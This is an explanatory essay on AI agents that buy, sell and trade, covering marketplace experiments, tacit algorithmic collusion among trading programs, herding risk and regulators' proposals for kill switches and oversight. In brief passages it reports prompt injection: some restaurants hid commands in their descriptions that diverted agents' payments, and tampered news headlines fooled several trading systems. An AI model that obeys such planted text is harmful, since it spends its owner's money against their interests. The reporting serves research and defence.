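Pricing programs, including the language-model sellers in the collusion experiments, choose a price for a product that somebody else has described. Newer language-model agents can also handle the rest of the deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on one that was looking for any kind of bicycle for up to $100, though nobody had written a form for bicycles or a rule for part exchange. It offered paintings and Halloween decorations in part exchange, found an old folding bike at $75, pointed out that the tyres and a latch needed work, and settled on $65.

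This flexibility gives an agent more ways to go wrong. The Amazon booksellers' programs could only set a bad price, but a language-model agent can also buy the wrong item, reveal its owner's budget or make a false promise.

### From instruction to payment

An agent that spends money has to show that somebody authorised the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with "mandates", which are cryptographically signed instructions. Over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, worked on it (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). With x402, a standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a web server can answer a program's request with a price, and the program pays it and repeats the request. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people buy from shops inside a chatbot.

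Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market that shows the steps of a purchase. One of its invented customers wants crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Suppose she also signs a mandate, although the simulation has no mandates.

1. The customer tells her agent what she wants and signs a mandate. She has the most control at this point, because she can still change anything at no cost.
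2. The agent searches and receives a list of restaurants with descriptions that the restaurants supplied.
3. It sends questions to some of them, and their agents reply. The customer could read the messages and step in, but she would have to keep up.
4. A restaurant's agent proposes an order with items, quantities and a price. If the mandate has to name the exact order, she sees the proposal before she signs. If she has already approved anything under $15, her agent can accept without asking.
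5. Her agent sends a payment that names the proposal it is accepting, and the marketplace records the transaction.
6. The restaurant receives the money and supplies the food. She can now only complain or ask for a refund, and the simulated market has no refunds.

The signature proves who authorised the payment and on what terms, but not that the agent compared enough restaurants or that the restaurant has live music. Approving each proposal gives the customer a chance to catch such mistakes, but it takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

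### Announcements and real money

AP2's 60 backers show that payment companies expect agents to spend money, but not how much agents spend now. The number of new agents is also a poor guide to current spending. Over 17,000 agents had launched by September 2025 on Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people create agents and sell digital tokens linked to them. The platform's team told Yu, Zhao and Sui that most were basic connections to other software and that few could carry out advanced trades (*Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, 2026).

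Yu and colleagues studied investment agents in decentralised finance, where programs on public blockchains handle trading and lending without a bank or broker. Because the transactions are public, researchers can compare what a project promises with what it does. From over 1,900 AI-branded projects, they picked ten that differed in size and strategy. Three traded with pooled money, two moved deposits between schemes that pay a return, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallets, so the researchers could see their trades but could not tell whether a program or a person had made them.

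The amounts under management were often tiny. AIXBT's token had 421,080 holders, but the project managed $3,393. Axelrod's tokens were worth $22.7 million in total at their peak, but the fund it managed never held more than $2,244. People who bought such tokens were mostly betting that others would want them later.

Across 11 projects, the agents' funds were still $34.3 million ahead at the end of February 2026, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down $191.7 million, an average of about $207 each. About 62% of wallets lost money, and the top 1% of winning wallets took 81% of all gains. Tokens fell an average of 93% from their peaks. A token could fall this far even if its fund made money, because nothing reliably passed the fund's profits on to token holders.

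These figures are approximate because the method counted gifts and transfers of tokens as purchases. The researchers work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. These companies would gain little from exaggerating the losses, though they might prefer the paper's conclusion that the market is merely immature. The losses are better evidence about speculation on agents than about how well agents trade.

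### A market for 69 colleagues

In December 2025, Anthropic tested agents that traded ordinary goods in its San Francisco office. Its Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then made offers in a shared chat channel and closed deals, and people had no say between the interview and the handover of the goods. The company says it does not recommend using agents this way in the real world.

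Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets counted, an all-Opus one, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

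The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that its estimates of the price gaps may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good deals.

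People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but with so few people the survey could also have missed a modest preference for Opus. Participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, whereas a real customer would see only one set and have even less chance of spotting the difference.

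Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help either. Sellers who did this got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had asked for more in the first place. If this holds elsewhere, people with weak agents could not make up for the disadvantage with better instructions. Anthropic notes that other researchers did find that the way people instruct their agents affects results. Anthropic sells the stronger model, so it benefits from evidence that stronger models get better deals, but a study by outside researchers had already found the same pattern.

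### Weak buyers and weak sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. If the agents had not agreed after 30 rounds, the negotiation ended without a deal.

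Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. The researchers describe this as sellers earning up to 14% less, but their figures measure the sale price, so the loss of profit would be larger. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mainly reflect the most expensive properties.

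Weak buyers lost much less here than in Anthropic's market. One likely reason is that these buyers knew the retail price, which gave even a poor negotiator a price to aim below, whereas a second-hand bike with a faulty latch has no such reference price.

Some agents also exceeded their owners' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in nearly 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, but even the much stronger o3 and GPT-4.1 overspent in 2% to 3%. A payment system can prevent this by checking the budget outside the language model and refusing any payment that would exceed it.

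An agent can pay too much without exceeding its spending limit. Some buyers with generous budgets told the seller how much they had, and paid more than the retail price after the seller raised its price towards that figure. Average discounts were smallest at high budgets and differed by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap is inevitable, because a buyer who cannot afford the retail price can only agree to a lower one. But agents with plenty of money also tended to accept the first price within their budget, so an owner may do better by setting a tight limit. A tight limit could instead lead to too much haggling, because weak buyers on low budgets sometimes continued until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

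### The first acceptable offer

In a larger market, an agent must also decide which sellers to contact and when to stop looking. Bansal and colleagues tested this with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents, using invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. They scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, they are worth $22 to the customer. She gains $10 if she pays $12 at a restaurant with music and outdoor seating. If she pays $9 at a restaurant without music, she loses the full $9 because the order's fit is 0.

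When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. With an ordinary keyword search, most of the commercial models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. That rule ignored music and seating, so the agents' questions to restaurants evidently helped.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini contacted all of them, but that did not improve its results.

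Bansal and colleagues think part of the explanation is that agents accept offers too early. Every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time, and third proposals rarely succeeded. They estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 among contractors. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt a customer if all the offers are equally good, but if the fastest business is worse, the customer loses, and businesses gain more from replying sooner than from improving what they sell.

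This could lead to a race for speed like the one on stock exchanges that handle orders one at a time and have to fill the first. It may be easier to stop here, because a customer who wants dinner can usually wait another minute. A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and deliver them together, much like a batch auction. No one has tested this in the simulated market, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini showed little preference for businesses near the top of a search list, so they might compare simultaneous offers more fairly.

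The researchers also let restaurants lie, so some claimed fake awards or invented popularity, and others warned of food poisoning at their rivals. A few used an attack known as prompt injection, hiding commands in their descriptions telling agents to choose that restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest restaurant. A signed mandate would not stop such a payment, because it would be within the customer's limit.

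### The economic case for agents

Economists who expect large gains from agents usually start with transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs help explain why firms exist, since employing someone can be cheaper than making a new contract for every task. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents may soon do much of this work at very low cost. Firms might then buy more services from outside, and people could make deals that are not worth the effort today.

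Suppose a homeowner could save $60 on a repair by getting ten quotes, but each quote takes 20 minutes to arrange. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the search costs $100, so she hires the first plumber she finds. An agent that collects the quotes for $1 leaves her $59 better off. The most efficient plumbers also win more work, which gives the others a reason to improve.

Shahidi and colleagues expect other gains. An agent could work out which phone contract suits its owner's actual use, so phone companies would earn less from customers who choose badly. It could also negotiate for months, because waiting takes it little effort. Some matching systems require each person to rank more options than almost anyone has the patience for. An agent might infer the ranking from a conversation, which could allow such systems to spread to job markets or dating.

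Some of these gains disappear when everyone has an agent. Suppose 100 homeowners each ask one of ten plumbers for a quote, so each plumber answers ten requests on average. If their agents all ask every plumber, each plumber has to answer 100 requests to win the same ten jobs. This hardly matters if software can write the quotes, but it takes much more time if the plumber has to visit each house. A charge for each request, like the one IBM's researchers suggested for shopbots, would make agents more selective. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI programs for access.

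Businesses may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers persisted after the arrival of the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them. An agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user towards products that earn the platform more. An agent that the user brings has less reason to do this, but the platform can restrict its access.

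The experiments give some reason for caution about the larger claims. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, write that agents can evaluate thousands of options at once, but most of the agents in the simulated market contacted only a few businesses and did worse with longer lists. Better models may overcome this, and even an agent with limited abilities can save time on a routine purchase. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether society as a whole would gain from such agents.

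### Wants that nobody has stated

The transaction-cost argument mostly assumes that people know what they want and that the main difficulty is trading. The economist Friedrich Hayek saw competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody knew beforehand, including what people want and what it costs to supply. On this view, an agent that pursues a fixed objective does only part of a buyer's work. A buyer who visits a house with large windows may realise how much she cares about light. An agent looking for three bedrooms under a certain price would not make that discovery for her, and might never show her the house.

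Bansal and colleagues could not test this, because their customers' wants were fixed from the start. Anthropic's market offers two anecdotes. One employee's agent guessed his taste very well from a short interview, but it only repeated a choice he had already made, buying him a snowboard identical to the one he owned. In another deal, two agents arranged for an employee to spend a free day with a colleague's dog, which no catalogue would have listed.

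Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to become better at discovering preferences. A house-hunting agent might notice that its client keeps choosing homes near parks and ask whether green space matters to her. But it learns this by watching her choose, so it has less to learn from as it takes over more of her choices.

The objection is weaker for prices, because competing agents can discover a price that nobody specified. An Opus agent in the office market asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The agents' bids still depended on what their owners had said they liked and could spend, so the price could reflect only wants that the owners had mentioned or an agent had guessed.

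### How separate should an agent economy be?

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether they arise spontaneously as people adopt agents or are designed for a purpose, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy and vice versa. In these terms, the simulated restaurant market was designed and almost sealed off. The office market was also designed, but real goods changed hands. The crypto agents arose largely spontaneously in a very permeable market, and their token holders lost money.

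Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading towards a large agent economy that is both spontaneous and permeable. No single firm can change this, because permeability depends on what everyone does. A company that confined its agents to a test market would avoid some risks but lose business to companies whose agents could pay suppliers directly.

One of their proposals is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. For example, if agents could convert no more than $1 million a day, a crash among them could pull at most that much out of the human economy each day. The limit would also delay ordinary payments, and a completely sealed agent economy would be useless to people, so the best limit depends on how much trade people want between the two economies.

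They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants bargain continually on their owners' behalf. Small advantages would then add up. If a weak agent pays 2% more, a household that spends $50,000 a year through it loses $1,000, while one that spends $5,000 loses $100. A better agent that costs $300 a year would be worth buying only for the first household. Richer people would therefore get better prices, and could spend some of the savings on still better agents.

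To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. They base this on an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin designed so that, at the end, nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. They also suggest that when two assistants are competing for the same holiday flat, one could give it up in return for currency to spend on something its user cares about more. Even with equal budgets, users with stronger agents would have an advantage, because those agents would spend their currency more skilfully. People without an agent would need some other way to take part.

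Other safeguards would help agents decide whom to trust. A marketplace could give a seller's agent a signed record of completed sales, which a buyer's agent could check before paying. Checking that each account belongs to a different person would stop anyone from claiming several shares of the currency. Cryptography could let a buyer prove that it has enough money without revealing its budget. That would remove one reason for the disclosures that led some of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study to overpay, though an agent might still mention its budget in conversation.

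Since people could not review every exchange, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Software would monitor every transaction and flag suspicious ones. A second automated system would examine those and could freeze accounts or payments while it gathered evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases. If a market handled 10 million transactions a day, the first level flagged one in a thousand, and the second resolved 99% of those, people would have a manageable 100 cases a day to decide.

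The plan depends on tamper-proof records and on the first level detecting suspicious activity. It should work reasonably well for stolen credentials or an agent that suddenly spends a hundred times its usual amount. But a price that stays 5% too high for years would probably look normal, as would an agent that always accepts the first offer. Human reviewers would not see either unless they also checked a random sample of the transactions the software had passed.

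## Learning agents in financial markets and the supervisors' response, from 2024

Checking a random sample of transactions is less suited to financial markets than to small, separate purchases, because one large sale changes the value of everyone else's holdings and a crash may be over before anyone has read the sample. Many trading programs now learn their own strategies. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, put trading based on machine learning at 60% to 70% of share volume in the United States and other large markets. Earlier estimates for all high-frequency trading were about as high, so this figure may include many programs that follow fixed rules.

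Private investors also use AI, mostly for advice. *Machine Spirits*, a 2026 study of speculation among language-model traders, cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. It also reports that 37% of those who used AI did so for investment research and recommendations.

### Thirty investors and one fund

Anand and colleagues set out their experiments in full in *Ex Machina*, which the European Central Bank (ECB) published without endorsing its views. They put AI agents into a simple game about a mutual fund. Fifty investors each own one share. Twenty of them always stay in the fund, and the other 30 must choose between redeeming their share now for 1 and waiting for a later payment. The fund has to sell assets in a hurry to pay those who leave, so each redemption uses up 1.25. If W investors redeem, each one who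 stays receives

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 when nobody redeems, 1.00 when 20 others redeem and 0.79 when all 29 do.

Redeeming is always better when θ is below 0.5. Staying is better when θ is above about 0.76, even if the other 29 investors leave. (The paper gives 0.77, but its formula yields 0.764.) In between, each investor does best by copying the rest, so in theory either a full run on the fund or no run is possible.

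The researchers first trained Q-learning investors in 25 separate runs of 500,000 rounds each. All 30 investors redeemed when θ was below about 0.558 and stayed invested when it was higher. An investor would choose the same cut-off if it expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

They then replaced the learners with 30 copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1, all given the same instructions. The copies agreed when θ was very low or very high but split in the middle range. At a θ of 0.55, some reasoned that the others would choose what was best for everyone, and stayed. Others redeemed, either treating the rest as equally likely to stay or go or preparing for the worst.

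This kind of disagreement prevents a full run but lowers the payoff for the agents that stay. At a θ of 0.7, the Q-learners all stay and receive 1.40 each. If ten language models leave, the rest receive 1.31 each, and nobody could have predicted from the instructions how many would leave.

### Learning from bad luck

The Q-learners did much worse when the fund was changed to earn its full return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This should have made no difference, since the average return was the same as before, and the language models behaved almost exactly as they had. But the Q-learners kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85, where staying was better whatever the others did.

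Suppose, for example, that θ is 0.8, everybody stays, and a program correctly values staying at 1.6 and redeeming at 1. The learning rate is 0.1, so each default lowers its estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. After five defaults in a row the estimate is 0.94, and the program starts to redeem. Such a run happens only about once in 3,000 tries, but training is long enough for it to happen several times. A program that redeems gets 1 every time and learns nothing more about staying unless it experiments, which it does less and less as training goes on. Its redemption also lowers the payoff for those still in the fund, so others are more likely to follow.

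Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. Anand and colleagues tested what would weaken it. When investors still received 0.75 after a default, with the average return unchanged, the cut-off fell by about 0.2, and the programs no longer left a fund in which staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed the run. When the fund could also run out of cash, so that those late in the queue got nothing, the cut-off rose to about 0.95.

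The language models became easier to predict when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. All 30 then used the same kind of rule, redeeming if their estimate was below a threshold. At a θ of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. Inaccurate estimates made the Q-learners redeem more.

These results come from one language model that made each decision once, with no earlier rounds to learn from, and the researchers never put both kinds of investor in the same fund. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, as the language-model agents redeemed less in the middle range when all mention of investing was removed. Still, the gap between the two kinds of agent is large enough to support the paper's first recommendation, that regulators find out which kinds of AI are in use at firms. A stress test based on one kind could produce badly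 wrong results for a market made up mostly of the other.

### Speculators that hold back

Other trading programs have coordinated on a profitable outcome, unlike the Q-learning investors, whose coordination hurt them all. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators who know something about a share's value that other traders do not. The speculators' programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

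Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $10 is worth $12. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 50 cents and, for simplicity, both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 1,333 shares, the price reaches $11.33 and each makes $889. If each buys only 1,000, the price stops at $11 and each makes $1,000. Either could then make $1,125 by buying 1,500 while the other still bought 1,000, so this restraint lasts only if something deters them both from buying more.

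Goldstein (2026), in slides for an ECB forum, described two ways the programs end up holding back. In the first, which he called "artificial intelligence", the programs use the price as a trigger. If the price moves further than restrained trading would explain, they go back to trading heavily, so a program that buys the extra 500 shares gains once and then makes losses. This works only if other people's trades do not move the price much, since otherwise a program cannot distinguish a rival's extra purchases from noise.

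In noisy markets, the programs hold back because of what Goldstein called "artificial stupidity". They discard some strategies too early, after bad results that were partly chance. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the error makes money for the speculators. Economists who study pricing software disagree about whether high prices come from punishment or poor learning. The trading simulations suggest that both can happen, depending on how noisy the market is.

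In both cases the market becomes less liquid and prices contain less information. In the example, the price is $11 instead of $11.33, so anyone who relies on it to judge the company gets a figure further from the true value of $12. A supervisor looking for messages between the two firms would find none.

### Planned bubbles

Q-learning programs of this sort react to what has just happened, but the same three economists have also modelled speculators that plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* puts these speculators in a market with trend followers, who buy because the price has risen, and arbitrageurs, who would normally bet against a price that is too high but have too little capital to hold it down.

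Suppose a share is worth $100. The speculators together buy 10,000 shares at an average of $102, which takes the price to $104. Trend followers see the rise and buy, pushing the price to $110. The speculators then sell at an average of $107 as the price falls back, making $50,000, largely at the trend followers' expense. Coordination matters because a speculator who sold early could end the rise before the others profit. Goldstein's slides link this behaviour to higher volatility and crash-like reversals.

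Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulating trend followers. Such manipulation would probably be harder to prosecute than spoofing, because every order is genuine and the speculators need not have agreed on anything. In the model, the strategy can be profitable if there are enough trend followers and too little capital trading against them. One would need trading firms' records to tell whether their programs have found it.

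The prompts given to language-model traders can affect the size of a bubble. In experiments published in April 2026, researchers scored the traders' written reasoning for 20 possible behavioural mechanisms, then changed the prompts to strengthen or weaken particular ones. The bubbles grew or shrank significantly as a result. A firm might use this method to make its own trader less likely to feed a bubble, but it cannot control its rivals' prompts.

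### When investors share a model

Supervisors worry most that many firms will use similar models and therefore make the same trades. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports on research by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University, who studied nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. This is consistent with similar models producing similar trades, but funds can also become more alike because they buy the same data or copy the same index. In Meng and Chen's model, half of the extra profit from a good trading signal could disappear within about a year and a half, down from five to seven years.

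Choosing different models may help less than expected. Klement argues in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that they tend to give the same answer because they use the same data. He also describes tests in which the finance professor Andrew Lo and colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios about a share, varying factors including its valuation and recent price movements. The more capable a model was, the less its answers changed with the scenario. Klement concludes that better models will increasingly repeat the same advice whatever the market conditions.

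The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If n models are each typically wrong by an amount e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of their estimates is typically wrong by

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose seven models each misjudge a share's value by about $10. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is off by about $3.80. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is off by about $8.10, and adding any number of similar models cannot bring it below about $7.70. If these models set prices, the market would correct far less of each one's error than a market of independent analysts would.

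Shared weaknesses can also attract attackers. The Straits Times reports that researchers at the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading systems on language models and fooled all ten by swapping letters in news headlines for near-identical characters or embedding hidden text. In the worst case, tampering with news about one share on one day lowered a system's total return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points. If many firms used the same system, a single altered headline could trigger orders from all of them at once.

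In the fund experiment, however, 30 identical copies of one model still made different choices, probably because the game had no single right answer in the middle range. Models with the same data may more readily produce similar estimates of what a share is worth. If so, shared models are more likely to cause herding when the data point clearly in one direction, even if the data are wrong.

### Two markets with the same volatility

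Supervisors would like to detect herding before it causes a crash. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows that the usual risk measures can miss it completely. In her model, herd-followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, while stabilising traders do the opposite. The return in each period is

return = b × (direction of the last move) + noise of size s

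The direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If the market is full of stabilising traders instead, the push has the same size but the opposite sign.

Suppose b and s are both 1%. In the herding market, returns after a rise are spread around +1% and returns after a fall around −1%. In the stabilising market it is the other way round. Rises and falls are equally common in both, so half of all returns are spread around +1% and half around −1%. An analyst who ignores the order of the returns gets the same distribution from both markets.

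Most common risk measures ignore the order of returns. Volatility, the typical size of the returns, is about 1.4% in both markets. Value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds in only, say, 5% of periods, is also the same in both, as is trading volume.

The two markets differ in how long falls last. After a fall in the herding market, the next return is spread around −1%, so the chance of another fall is 84% and the average fall lasts 1 / (1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 periods. In the stabilising market, the chance of another fall is only 16%, and the average fall lasts 1.19 periods. About 50% of falls in the herding market last at least five periods, compared with about one in 1,600 in the stabilising market.

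A firm would notice this if it measured its losses over ten periods at a time, but not if it measured one period and multiplied by a fixed factor to estimate ten.

A very simple statistic can tell the two markets apart. Count how often a return has the same direction as the one before it. If the answer is more than half the time, the market is herding. Aldridge proves that when b is no larger than s, the chance of error is at most δ after

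n = 9 × (s/b)² × ln(1/δ)

observations. The next table applies her formulas with a 5% chance of error.

| b as a share of s | Average fall when herding | Average fall when stabilising | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 periods | 1.19 periods | 27 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 periods | 1.45 periods | 108 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 periods | 1.85 periods | about 2,700 |

The formula overestimates how many observations are needed. Calculating the odds directly shows that five are enough when b equals s, and a little over 400 when b is a tenth of s. With any method, halving the feedback roughly quadruples the data required, though weaker feedback also does less harm.

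### What the model leaves out

Aldridge assumes that the noise in each period is independent of the noise before it and has the same typical size, but real markets have calm weeks and volatile ones. Her herd-followers respond only to the last move, and the strength of the feedback stays constant, whereas in a real crash it can change within minutes. Her traders also use an automated market maker instead of the order books that share exchanges use. This type of program, common in cryptocurrency trading, sets the price by a formula from the amounts of two assets it holds.

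Hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies between March 2024 and February 2026 contained no significant sign of net herding or stabilising. Yet hours with losses above 2% came in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours, compared with the 1.02 to 1.04 expected if they were independent. Aldridge attributes the difference to the clustering of volatile periods. A supervisor who looked only at the length of falls could have mistaken these longer runs for herding, so any practical test has to allow for changes in volatility.

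The model also explains why inspecting one firm's results may reveal little. The model's herd-follower is always fully invested, half invested or out of the market, and it moves down one step after each fall. Its losing streaks therefore last at most two periods, because by then it has sold everything. Its selling prolongs the fall for everyone else, but its own records show only brief losses.

### Who would trade against the herd?

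In Aldridge's market, agents do better by buying ahead of a herd that is still buying than by buying when the herd sells. This strategy becomes more profitable as more traders use it, because trends then last longer. Even clever agents don't make money by buying when the herd sells, because nothing outside the market anchors the price and they have to pay a fee to trade.

The share of learning agents that end up riding the herd's trades depends on the share that start out doing so. In one simulation, it shrank from 15% to about 1%, and in another it grew from 40% to 98%. If every learning agent rode the herd's trades, the average fall would lengthen from 2.6 periods to 3.6.

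Market makers can steady this market because they are paid to take the other side. On their own, they shorten the average fall to 2.0 periods. But their profits shrink as trends lengthen, and beyond a certain point they all leave. In Aldridge's worked example, they leave when the riders' capital exceeds 0.51 and return only when it is below 0.21. (The herd's own trading is 0.3 on the same scale.) Market makers who were trading profitably when the riders' capital was 0.4 therefore leave if it rises to 0.6, and stay away if it falls back to 0.4, because trends are longer without them and market making no longer pays.

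Aldridge's model corrects the argument that variety steadies markets. Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a few traders with contrary strategies could calm a crowded market, but in the model nobody who pays to trade would choose such a strategy. Aldridge proposes raising the reward for market makers, because a fee on all trading can discourage traders from following the herd but gives nobody a reason to trade against it. Higher rewards may help a little, but American stock exchanges already paid market makers such rebates in May 2010, and many still withdrew.

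### From one firm's switch to the whole market's

Jonathan Hall set out the case for concern in *Monsters in the deep* (May 2024). Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, imagined a trading program called Val that learns to estimate what assets are worth. Val outperforms people, so investors move their money to it and human traders leave. Markets become more efficient in good times but less able to absorb a shock.

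Hall accepted that a market of such programs could be as diverse as a market of people, but he doubted that it would be. In his view, human traders differ partly because of their limitations. None can read everything, so each notices different things. Once programs can take in all the available data and firms agree on the best design, no firm has a financial reason to pay for a different one.

He stressed that he was describing possible future systems, and that trading firms were being cautious. As he understood it, firms used deep learning to find trading signals but put them into simpler programs. He wanted anyone who went further to have stop limits inside the program, human oversight outside it and a kill switch, with the manager responsible for the result.

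In January 2026 a committee of MPs said that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The two regulators agreed in April to take steps.

On 29 June Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI's sudden improvement that spring had surprised central banks and that they should expect more surprises. She said firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Computer Weekly quotes her as saying that "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. This went further than Hall had in 2024. A manager can remain responsible for a program without approving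 its trades, but must then oversee it by setting limits in advance and noticing trouble in time.

Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that these could include circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. The Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

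In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. The Financial Policy Committee said at the time that technology was increasing risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined. Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

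Later that month the whole committee issued a similar warning about what could happen as firms use AI agents more widely in payments, trading and investment. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee had examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or deal with one another across different firms. In two and a half years, the committee had made Hall's thought experiment part of its regular assessment.

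### Knowing when to press it

A kill switch is easiest to justify when a program is obviously broken, as Knight Capital's was in 2012. It is much harder to justify in the case Hall worried about, where a tiny change in prices flips a program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A person watching could not easily tell whether the program had made an error or found something important in the prices. If it had found something important, stopping it would keep bad news out of prices, which might then fall further when trading resumed.

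Statistical monitoring can help, but false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a crash driven by herding starts on one trading day in 1,000, or about once every four years, and a monitoring program is right 95% of the time on both crash days and ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it will raise about 50 false alarms and probably one true one. A supervisor who acted on every alarm would stop the market needlessly about once a month, but after 30 false alarms, a supervisor might ignore the next one. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would leave about one false alarm for each true one. By Aldridge's formula, that takes 62 observations instead of 27 even when the feedback is strong, and the crash may be over by then.

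Existing trading halts avoid the problem because they respond to price moves whatever the cause. Anand and colleagues favour safeguards of this kind because they do not depend on knowing which AI systems are in use. But halting share trading does not stop investors from withdrawing money from a fund, which needs its own rules for suspending redemptions. Speculators who keep a price slightly wrong for months would not trigger a halt either.

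A switch aimed only at AI has further difficulties. Somebody would have to decide whether AI includes a simple program that trades on signals found by deep learning, which Hall described as current practice in 2024. If the switch also turned off market makers, it would remove buyers when they were most needed, and Aldridge's model suggests they might not return as soon as conditions improved. A British switch also would not stop the same agents from trading in New York, which is one reason Breeden called for international cooperation before a crisis.

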